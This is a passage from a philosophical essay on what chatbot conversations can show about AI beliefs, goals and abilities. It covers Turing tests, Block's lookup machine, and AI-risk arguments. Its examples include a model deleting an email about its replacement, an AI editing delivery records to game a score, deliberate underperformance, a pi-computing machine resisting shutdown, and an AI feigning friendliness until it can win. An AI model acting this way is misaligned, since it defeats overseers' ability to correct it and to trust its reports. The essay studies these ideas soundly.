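Shevlin has a more general reply to anyone who says that a model "just" predicts the next word. He draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued that scientists can describe the same system at several levels. A physiologist can explain how someone detects cold by describing the firing of nerve cells, but it would be odd to conclude that the person doesn't believe it is cold or want a jumper. Similarly, a complete description of a model's arithmetic doesn't rule out a description in terms of beliefs. Shevlin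 thinks this shows that sceptics need a better reason to deny that models have beliefs, though he doesn't think it proves that they do.

### Whether fluent text shows goals

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story doesn't understand English, but it has a goal. It is lonely, so it cuts the cable and impersonates B to get company. A lack of understanding therefore doesn't rule out goals, or even deception. Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, that doesn't settle whether a chatbot has goals.

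A language model's statements about what it wants are very weak evidence that it has goals. When a friend says she wants to leave, that is good evidence that she does, because she would be much less likely to say it if she didn't. But a language model has learned from text in which people constantly say what they want, so, as Shevlin points out, we would expect it to talk about its wishes whether or not it had any.

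Models also describe plans that they could not carry out. Shevlin mentions an experiment in which Anthropic let a model nicknamed Claudius run a vending machine business in its offices. Although it had no body, Claudius announced that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The best reply is that we can often predict a model's behaviour by assuming it has goals. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT is trying to be helpful will usually be right about what it will do with a request. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can predict people from their beliefs and desires because they really have them. Perhaps the same is true of models. Shevlin grants that this would have been implausible for early models because they changed voice and purpose so often, but developers have since trained assistants to keep a stable character. These assistants also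 search the web, respond to new information and work with other programs. He suggests that belief and desire may come in degrees, and that a model could have a little of both without having anything like pain or nausea, which depend much more on having a body.

This is a serious argument, but its evidence is what a system does over time, especially when something gets in the way. It gives no reason to trust a single sentence in which the system says it wants something. The sceptics are right that fluent text doesn't show goals, but they would be wrong to add that no behaviour of a language model ever could.

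### Chatbots as characters

When a chatbot writes, "I want to be free," Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we treat it as playing a part. Its training text is full of humans and fictional machines that fear death and resent captivity, and the model produces such a line when it would fit the conversation. On this account, the wish belongs to the character the chatbot is playing, just as a wish to poison an heir belongs to a novel's villain rather than to the novelist.

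The comparison with an actor is inexact because an actor usually knows which part they are playing. Shanahan and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, the model simulates a "superposition" of characters, meaning that several remain possible at once. Early in a conversation, the text might fit both a cheerful assistant and a resentful one. Which of them becomes more likely depends on the next word the software draws.

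Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles, even when developers have trained the models further on people's ratings. Some training of this kind makes models express a desire for self-preservation more often, but the researchers think it is just as mistaken to take that desire literally. Role-play explains why a chatbot would claim to have a childhood or a headache, and it lets people use ordinary words like "wants" to predict a reply without believing that anyone is suffering.

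Shevlin raises two difficulties. The practical one is that companion apps use affectionate language and the word "I" to make users forget they are dealing with a character. The other is that a human actor's intention to play a role explains why the character behaves consistently. If nobody is behind the chatbot's role, something else has to explain its consistency. Shanahan and colleagues recognise this problem too.

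For questions about danger, the more important difference between a chatbot's character and a novelist's villain is that the chatbot's character can sometimes act in the real world. Suppose a company connects a model to its email system, and the model, playing an assistant who doesn't want to be replaced, reads a message about a plan to replace it. The most fitting next line for this character might be a command to delete the message. If the software runs the command, the company loses the message whether the model wanted this or only the character did.

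Deleting one email would not amount to much of a goal. The character might be gone in the next conversation, or the model might stop at the first error message. It would be far more worrying if the same character appeared in every conversation and tried another method whenever the first one failed. We can't tell which of these will happen just by calling the behaviour role-play.

### LaMDA, Sydney and Moltbook

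In three well-known cases, a system's words matched its abilities to very different degrees. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. In the transcripts he released, LaMDA's replies described it as aware of its existence and feeling "happy or sad at times", and compared being turned off to death. They also listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, although it had neither. Some of Lemoine's questions invited such answers. For example, he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true.

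LaMDA was a conversational system that could also look up information and use a calculator and a translator. It couldn't do anything about being turned off. It was Lemoine who went public and, as Shevlin recounts, sought legal representation for it. Google fired him. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, both Google and the scientific community rejected his claim that LaMDA was sentient. The transcripts could not have settled whether it had goals either.

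Microsoft's Bing chatbot caused a bigger stir in February 2023. In a conversation of about two hours with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to be free and alive, and told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It said it wanted to be free after Roose had asked it to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people hide, so he had almost asked it for a character with forbidden wishes.

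The declarations of love are harder to dismiss, because the chatbot kept returning to them when Roose tried to change the subject, as a system with a goal would. But a model that continues a text also tends to continue its dominant theme, so the persistence fits both explanations. Sydney, which ran on GPT-4, could search the web and write replies, but it had no means of contacting Roose's wife and did not carry its memory of one conversation into the next. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and within days it limited them to five turns. The limit made such outbursts much rarer, which suggests that they depended heavily on what had built up in a long chat, though it doesn't rule out some tendency in the model itself.

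Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum that opened in January 2026, and its posters are supposed to be AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks for its owner. The agents swapped technical tips, mused about their identity and made up jargon, and some proposed secret languages. Tsementzis (2026), the founder of an AI company, argues in the opinion piece *We need a new Turing test* that prompting, repetition and training data explain the most widely shared posts better than any new kind of cognition does.

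People may have written some of the apparent plotting in the posts themselves, or told their agents to write it. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site didn't check whether a poster was an AI.

Unlike LaMDA and Sydney, many of these agents could act. They ran on OpenClaw, software that can let a model read its owner's email, change files and run commands on a computer. An agent with that much access could do serious damage after reading a malicious post, even if it had never written about freedom. Wiz also found that the site had left its database open, so an outsider could have taken over agents' accounts and posted in their names.

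## What matching answers can and cannot show about the process behind them

People who chat with a machine see its answers but have to guess at the process that produced them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would answer like a person without any intelligence of its own. Nobody could build it, and the reasons why help explain what a good conversation is evidence for.

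### Block's machine that looks up its answers

If a typed conversation can last at most an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and people can only type so fast. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep that side's character consistent, they might write what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

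The machine stores this list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. Unlike ELIZA, which rearranged its users' words, this machine only copies stored lines.

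In Block's view, the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it on the tape. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea for the machine to a sketch by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956.

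Block rejects the objection that every computer gets its intelligence from its programmers. He argues that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and it would then find answers that none of them had thought of. That intelligence would be the machine's own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if they owe most of it to their parents.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. This conclusion requires only that the machine be logically possible. Whether a real chatbot could work this way depends on how big its table of answers would have to be.

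### How large the table would have to be

Block considers an estimate that an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences would require 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tests that chatbots have passed were much shorter. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, and a typical judge sent each player about four messages in their five-minute games.

English is fairly predictable. After "how was your weeke", almost everyone types "nd". Shieber uses Shannon's 1951 estimate that each character of English adds only about one bit of information, making it about as hard to guess as a coin toss. Each extra character therefore doubles the number of likely messages. Four messages of 300 characters contain 1,200 characters, so the table needs about 2^1200 entries, or 10^361. Four messages of 30 characters, each about as long as "what did you do this weekend?",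 contain 120 characters and need about 2^120 entries, or 10^36. If all eight billion people on Earth wrote one reply a second, filling even the smaller table would take about five billion billion years.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The table has one reply for each sequence of messages from the judge, so its size depends only on what the judge might type. It covers only ordinary English, although some judges typed random letters, each of which carries nearly five bits. One bit per character is also an average for long passages, and small talk may be more predictable. At half a bit per character, the smaller table would need only about 10^18 entries, which the same eight billion people could write in under five years. The larger table would still need about 10^181.

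Shieber estimates how long a conversation such a table could handle if it filled the universe. Physicists' limits on how much information a region of space can hold imply that the universe can store at most about 10^120 bits. He generously raises this to 10^200, or roughly 2^670. The table would then fail after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. In a later paper, which he summarises in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he also considers limits on communication and reduces the time to a few seconds.

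Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that the physical limit holds however finely matter can be divided.

Real chatbots are too small to store an answer for every possible conversation. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed Jones and Bergen's test when given a persona, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits. Even the table with 10^18 entries would have more than 100,000 entries for each of those bits. LLaMa may have memorised replies to common openings such as "how are you", but it must produce most of its answers by some method that covers many cases at once.

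### From good answers to a general process

A handful of conversations can't prove that a machine would do well in others. In the 1970s the philosopher James Moor argued that passing a Turing test is good inductive evidence of intelligence, but not proof. As Shieber recounts, Douglas Stalker replied that a computational procedure would explain the machine's success better. Moor thought that intelligence explained it at least as well. Both explanations could be true, since a good enough procedure might be what makes a machine intelligent.

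Shieber tries to quantify this kind of evidence with an analogy to darts. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a board land in a red region of unknown size, that region probably covers more than half of the board, even though the darts touched very little of it. Each point on the board stands for a possible conversation, and the red region contains the ones that the machine can handle. If the machine could handle only half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would answer sensibly in at least 75 per cent of *k* randomly chosen ones would be less than about e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

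Matching answers are good evidence of general ability only if the questions are a random sample of everything a judge could ask. Judges in Jones and Bergen's games mostly made small talk, so nearly all their questions covered the same narrow range. Even a thousand good conversations about weekends are poor evidence that a machine can find a loophole in a contract.

A machine without a giant table may still be simple. Block proposes combining a fairly small table with ELIZA's tricks. This hybrid would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table in the thought experiment must be exhaustive, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That is a fair rule for a philosophical argument, but a judge in a real test also has to worry about tricks, since ELIZA fooled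 some people without a giant table.

What the machine's makers were trying to do also matters. The essay *The flawed Turing test* imagines an AI designed to track rats across a city. If it passed a Turing test, that would be very impressive, because nobody had prepared it for one. A machine designed to pass might have only the skills that the test rewards. Language models fall somewhere in between. Their basic training is to predict what people write, which is much closer to the test than tracking rats is, and Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt because it fooled people.

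### Why answers show ability better than goals

If someone gives the right answer to a new and difficult chess problem, they have solved it or had help from someone who did. But if they say they only want to help, they can easily be pretending.

Block also compares intelligence with pain. A good enough actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, because wanting to seem in pain can produce the same groans as pain. Desires are just as easy to fake, since behavior depends on all of a person's beliefs and desires together. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block's table is his attempt to describe such a pretender, and it is far too big to build. For real machines, then, good answers are decent evidence of ability, but the same answers could serve many different goals.

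Suppose a delivery company tries out two AI systems. In conversation, both say that they would report late deliveries honestly, and they answer every other question the same way. The company then gives each system access to its vans' schedules and its records, lets it run for a month, and scores it by how few late deliveries the records show. One system finds better routes. The other finds that it can edit the delivery times. The manager who chatted with them could not tell them apart, because neither had anything to gain from the records during those conversations.

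If both systems are language models, their commands are also text, so two models that gave the same response to every possible text would use the same tools in the same way. The difference must come from something that wasn't in the chats, such as a message from the database confirming that an edit has worked. Even if the manager had asked, "What would you do if you could change the records?", the answers might not have revealed the difference. That question is not the same text a system receives when it can actually change the records, and it may respond to the two differently.

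Answers are also better evidence that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. Block notes that an intelligent machine might act stupid if it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. The model that played a nerdy teenager in Jones and Bergen's study could answer far more questions than the character could, so a judge who assumed the model was as ignorant as the character would have badly underestimated it.

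### What would make a conversation more telling

Turing's 1950 article includes a harder question than most modern judges ask. The judge describes a chess position in which they have only a king, on its starting square. The hidden player has a king two squares in front of it and a rook in a corner at the other end of the board. After 15 seconds, the player answers by moving the rook to the judge's end of the board, which is checkmate.

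Turing's chess question tests a little planning, because the player has to work out where the judge's king could go next. A modern language model might remember the answer, since Turing's article has been in print for more than seventy years. The judge can check this by moving the player's king one square to the side. The rook's move is then no longer checkmate, because the judge's king can escape on the other side. A machine that only remembers the answer will get the new question wrong, while one that works out the position won't find it much harder.

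Turing also has the judge ask for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player takes about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away. A judge therefore learns more from a right answer to a difficult new question than from a wrong answer to an easy one.

The length of the test matters as well. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000 (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014), and the winnings will go to charity (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). The rules, quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, require each of three judges to interview one computer and three people for two hours each, or 24 hours in all. Only a test arranged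 by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can settle it. When Eugene Goostman's promoters announced a pass in 2014, Kurzweil did not claim victory. He published a conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was, and he expects many more dubious claims before a real success.

The forecasting site Metaculus has questions about this bet and about an even more demanding test. In October 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85 per cent chance that a computer would pass the bet's test in time. For *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022), the forecasters' estimate that month was May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to late 2033. "Long" means at least two hours, "informed" means that the judges and the human players are experts on AI and its typical mistakes, and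 "adversarial" means that they all try their best to expose the machine.

The pass mark for this test is low. The machine passes if at least half the judges find it more human than at least a fifth of the human players, which means just one player if there are five. The questions would be much harder than in Jones and Bergen's games, but the machine could pass without seeming as human as a typical person.

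Two hours would give the judges time to teach the player a newly invented game and see whether it improves, or to ask for a travel plan and then say that one of the trains has been cancelled. They could also check whether the player remembers what it has said about itself. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long texts, because each mistake becomes part of the text from which they predict the next word. If every word carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of an irrecoverable mistake, a model would have a 37 per cent chance of writing 1,000 words without one, but less than a 0.01 per cent chance of writing 10,000.

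A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 blog post, said that ChatGPT, when analysing a chess game, would falsely write that a player had captured the queen and then carry on as if it were true. Others replied that people also make such slips but notice and correct them. The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but later models have become much better at correcting themselves. A long test would show how well a particular model corrects its mistakes.

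The judge also has to choose the questions. Shieber points out that a transcript that convinces the judge shouldn't convince anyone else as much, because a reader can't tell whether someone picked questions the machine was sure to handle well. This is a good reason to be wary of impressive conversations posted online.

Harder questions and more time make a test better at measuring ability, including the ability to plan, but they reveal much less about goals. A machine whose goal is to pass has the same reason to answer well as a machine that has another goal and predicts that passing would help achieve it.

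### Yudkowsky's forecast about a one-hour test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, has treated passing a hard enough Turing test as a sign that the end is near. In a March 2016 comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, he wouldn't name a year in which AI would match people in general. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after a machine passed a "no-holds-barred" test of every human ability that judges can examine in a one-hour conversation. He wrote that an AI "needs to be strictly superhuman to pass as human", and that he would even be shocked if anyone built such a machine before the world ended.

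A machine has no body or childhood, so to pass for human it must work out how to imitate a human life, besides having human abilities. Turing noticed the same problem in reverse, that a man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly because he would be too slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

How much passing shows about a machine's abilities depends on whom it has to imitate. If it only has to pass for one person, it needs only the abilities that person would show, and it can play somebody who shows few, as GPT-4.5 did when it passed. If the judges can test every human ability, from writing Finnish poetry to diagnosing heart disease, no single person could meet the standard. A machine that did would by definition have a superhuman range of abilities, which would be alarming even if it didn't try to sound human.

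Yudkowsky had a different test in mind from Jones and Bergen's games. That humanity has survived since chatbots passed those games is therefore no evidence against his forecast, and their success is no sign that AI is about to pass his test.

Yudkowsky's two-year limit also depends on claims that no conversation could test. Caplan's post quotes him as saying that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, that machines with very different goals would all try to gain resources and control, and that their abilities might grow very quickly. Caplan accepted the point about resources and control and agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he saw no good reason to expect such rapid growth. Someone who agrees with Caplan could see a machine pass the one-hour test and still expect humanity to survive.

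Yudkowsky's list also includes the idea that a dangerous machine would keep its programmers convinced it was friendly until it was almost certain to win. If so, an hour of friendly conversation shouldn't reassure anyone about its goals. A pass alarms him because of how much the machine would have to be able to do.

### Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. He was replying to the common argument that a language model can't become smarter than the people whose writing it learned from.

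*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a web page that lists the products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. To write "8633, 89, 97", a person can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8633 first and has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are long. Scientists write down the results of an experiment after they have run it, but the model has to predict the results from the description of the experiment. The paper also compares a model that predicts human mistakes to an actress. She can play a character who makes mistakes without being equally prone to them herself.

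This is a good reply to the claim that human writing sets an upper limit. Even if a model predicted text as well as the cleverest person could, its training would still reward it for doing better. But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor very large numbers in this way. One commenter saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could become such good predictors.

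Yudkowsky also wrote that the task GPT models are trained on is harder than being a human. Another commenter objected that human brains make predictions too, for example about what the eyes will see next, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to deny that human text limits what a model can learn. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses the same comparison with the brain to answer people who say a model "just" predicts the next word.

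Yudkowsky's argument makes passing a Turing test less impressive. He writes that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one, and a Turing test requires only something realistic. If a judge asks about the weekend, the model can give any believable answer and doesn't have to guess what one particular student did on Saturday. Passing a short test therefore doesn't require the superhuman prediction that Yudkowsky describes, and it can't show whether a model is capable of it. This also counts against his earlier remark that a machine must be superhuman to pass as human.

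### Whether a model of text has to model its writers

Knowing what people believe and want makes it easier to predict what they will write. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes infer these beliefs and goals from the text. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" well, a model has to write like someone who believes rutabagas are sentient, although hardly anyone does.

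Andreas tried this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. Halfway through an article, he could tell the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote like that type 89 per cent of the time.

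Researchers have found similar things in networks trained on real text. Andreas describes an experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and they could make the network write praise or complaints by changing that unit's value. In another experiment, Belinda Li and colleagues edited a model's internal description of a beaker to say that it was empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour anything out of the beaker.

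A judge in a Turing test can see that the answers fit a person with certain beliefs, but many different processes could produce the same answers. If researchers change one part of a network and its answers change as they predicted, they have learned something about the process itself, but no judge in a Turing test has this kind of evidence.

The evidence that models represent goals is weaker. Andreas cites a test of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Andreas takes this as a sign that the model can represent a writer's desire to tell the truth. But the experimenters changed only the prompt and didn't look inside the model,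 which might only have learned that true statements tend to follow careful writing.

A model of text therefore doesn't always have to model the people who write it. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of writers' beliefs, desires and intentions. Simple clues are enough to predict many sentences. For example, a model can predict that a message full of capital letters will end in an exclamation mark without working out what made the writer angry.

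It is also possible to represent someone's goals without having them, as the novelist did with the murderous villain. Andreas says the encyclopedia network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because it writes from different beliefs in different articles.

A model's representation of an author controls what the model writes, so a goal it has only inferred for a character could still guide the model's actions if it had tools. But there is no obvious reason why learning to predict many different writers would make a model keep the same goal from one conversation to the next.

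## Optimization power as the measure of a dangerous AI

The argument that AI could wipe out humanity is decades older than chatbots that pass for people. The people who developed it asked what a machine could bring about and which goals it might have, and several of them warned readers not to imagine the machine as a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring a machine's optimization power in bits. One way of counting gives almost no bits for winning a Turing test, but other ways give very different answers.

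### How the argument developed

In 1951, a year after he published the imitation game, Turing gave a lecture in Manchester about machines that learn. He thought they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) connects this prediction to Turing's ideas about how machines might improve their own abilities.

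In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument for the explosion depends on the machine's skill at engineering and doesn't require it to be good at conversation.

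Good left open what the machine would do with its abilities. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed this idea into a thesis about which means are useful for almost any goal, and added a second thesis about which goals an intelligent machine could have.

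Yudkowsky (2006), a chapter on AI drafted for a book about global catastrophes that came out in 2008, describes a mistake it calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of them, without asking why the machine would bake any. Yudkowsky thought people on his own side made the same mistake if they argued that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could.

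Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks people will supply the motive by accident. He made this case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and again in the essay *If We Succeed* (2022). Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. In the essay, Russell argues that people can't describe everything they care about completely and correctly, so a very capable machine will pursue the wrong thing. He compares this to being granted three wishes and using the last one to undo the first two. He sees "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness". In the same essay, he calls the language understanding of current systems "brittle and often parrot-like", so his worry evidently didn't come from machines having begun to talk like people.

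Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic theorists, answer no to the question *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are worried about future systems, and their worry did not start with ChatGPT or earlier language models. Yudkowsky began working on the problem in 2001 and Soares in 2013.

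None of this makes the argument right. People can hold a mistaken view for sixty years, and because the argument isn't based on chatbots, chatbots provide no evidence for it.

### A machine that calculates pi

Bostrom's first thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve an end. A final goal is one pursued for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

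A machine might plan very well without realising that its goals are pointless or wrong. Some object that a really intelligent machine would realise this. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. To avoid a slight toothache on Monday, he would arrange to be in agony on Tuesday, and he might be very good at arranging it. Even if he is irrational, he can still plan. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be able to plan very well without being able to understand them.

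His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents would pursue them. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Suppose it calculates a trillion digits a day, and its owners intend to switch it off in four days. If it lets them, it will calculate four trillion more digits. But suppose it could try to block the switch, with a 10 per cent chance of running for a year and a 90 per cent chance of being switched off in four days as planned. Trying would yield an average of about 40 trillion digits (0.1 × 365 + 0.9 × 4). A machine that ranks plans only by digits will therefore try to block the switch, though it has no fear of death.

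The same ranking also favours getting a second computer, which would double the output. If the owners meant to retrain the machine to forecast the weather, it would have a reason to stop them, because it would no longer calculate pi afterwards. It would also have reasons to become better at planning and to develop better technology. Bostrom adds that the machine might cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, and turn against them once it no longer did.

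Real programs have calculated trillions of digits of pi without resisting anyone. They follow a fixed procedure and don't predict what will happen when someone switches them off. The imaginary machine is dangerous because it compares plans that involve its owners and can act on the best one, not because it is good at calculating pi.

Giving the machine a modest goal may not help. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32, since each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had a downside or it had something better to do.

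But Bostrom discusses several limits to instrumental convergence. A machine that can't easily turn resources into anything useful has little reason to collect them, and one with rivals of similar power faces a much more complicated choice. More intelligence isn't always useful either. For example, a young sea squirt swims around until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

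Russell and his colleagues found an exception. If a machine's goal is to do what people want, and it is unsure what that is, then under certain assumptions it has no incentive to stop them from switching it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence of what they want. So the pi machine's resistance comes from its fixed goal and not from intelligence alone.

### Why the theorists warn against picturing a person

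Under the orthogonality thesis, a very clever AI need not be curious or kind, or enjoy refined company, as someone who pictures it as a person is likely to expect. Instrumental convergence explains how a machine could do harm without the anger or hunger for power that the same person might expect of a dangerous AI. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do so. Similarly, the pi machine blocks the switch as a means to its goal, without feeling any urge.

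The habit of picturing a person is hard to break. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. The subjects said they believed God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they described him as in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other subjects heard the same stories told about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same mistake, but to a lesser degree.

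People can also make this mistake when arguing that AI is safe. A commenter on Caplan's 2016 blog post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had pointed out that children are interested in other children and goats in other goats, and concluded that very intelligent AIs would mostly be interested in each other, not in people. But children and goats evolved to live in groups. A machine built to calculate pi would seek out others only if that helped it calculate more digits.

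### What Yudkowsky asked Caplan to deny

Caplan's post was a reply to Yudkowsky, who had asked which of four statements about unfriendly AI he denied.

| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. | Agrees that they are not automatically nice, and finds the rest too full of jargon to judge. |
| An AI can harm people without hating them, because it has other uses for what they are made of. AIs with very different goals would seek resources and control. | Agrees. |
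| AIs may gain abilities very quickly, or become far more capable than people. | Disagrees. |
| Together, these points make unfriendly AI a critical problem. | Disagrees. |

The fourth statement is the conclusion, so there are only three premises. None of them depends on whether a machine can pass for human. The second does involve talking in one place, where it mentions convincing the programmers that the machine is friendly. A machine that talks well would be better at this, but talking well is one more useful means, like having more computers, and it doesn't show what the machine would use it for.

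Caplan thought that AIs being "not automatically nice" was a weak reason to worry, because no species is automatically nice. He said the argument needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose, and that scared him no more than the un-nice governments we already have.

A commenter called John pointed out a problem with this answer. If an AI can be harmful just because it has other uses for people's atoms, as Caplan had agreed, then people could build a dangerous one by accident, without a malicious government being involved. I think that objection succeeds against Caplan's point about governments, but he can still rely on his rejection of the third statement. If no machine becomes much more capable than people, then people can probably stop one that behaves badly.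 Much of the disagreement is therefore about how powerful machines will become, and how quickly.

### Yudkowsky's measure of power

Yudkowsky's chapter defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces and so has coherent effects on the world. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. If the friend lived in another part of the city, all the turns would be different but the destination would be the same.

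Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) and a second blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), turn this into a number. One lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by what the system prefers, and counts how many are at least as good as the one it reached:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

If a machine chooses the best of 1,024 timetables, the fraction of timetables at least as good as its choice is 1/1,024, and its optimization power is 10 bits. If it chooses the fourth best, the fraction is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and its power is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction, so a fraction of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits.

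In a three-party Turing test, the judge decides whether the machine or the person is the human. If the machine's goal is to be picked and the judge picks it, it has reached the better of two possible outcomes, which is 1 bit of optimization power. If the judge picks the person, both outcomes are at least as good as the one the machine reached, so it gets 0 bits. By this measure, a single game can show at most 1 bit.

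We can measure an AI's optimization power without deciding whether it really thinks. Yudkowsky imagines someone calling an AI mechanical and "not really intelligent" while it hacks into the internet and wipes out humanity. "You are still dead," he points out. An AI that can hardly steer events can't do much harm or good, however deep its thoughts are.

This measure resembles the Turing test in that both depend only on results. *What is Intelligence?*, published in 2013 by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, treats this as an advantage because people usually care more about how well a machine performs than how it does so. Ned Block's objection that a machine might produce intelligent behaviour by looking up stored answers has less force here, because carrying out a working plan to kill everyone would be just as deadly if the machine had looked the plan up.

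### How the number changes with what one counts

The comparison between 20 bits and 1 bit is less impressive than it looks, because the number of bits depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose a machine plays 100 games and judges pick it in 73 of them, about as often as they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt. If the whole series counts as one outcome, there are 2^100 possible outcomes. Only about one in 430,000 has 73 or more wins, so the machine's power is about 19 bits, even though it is no better at conversation than when each game counted separately.

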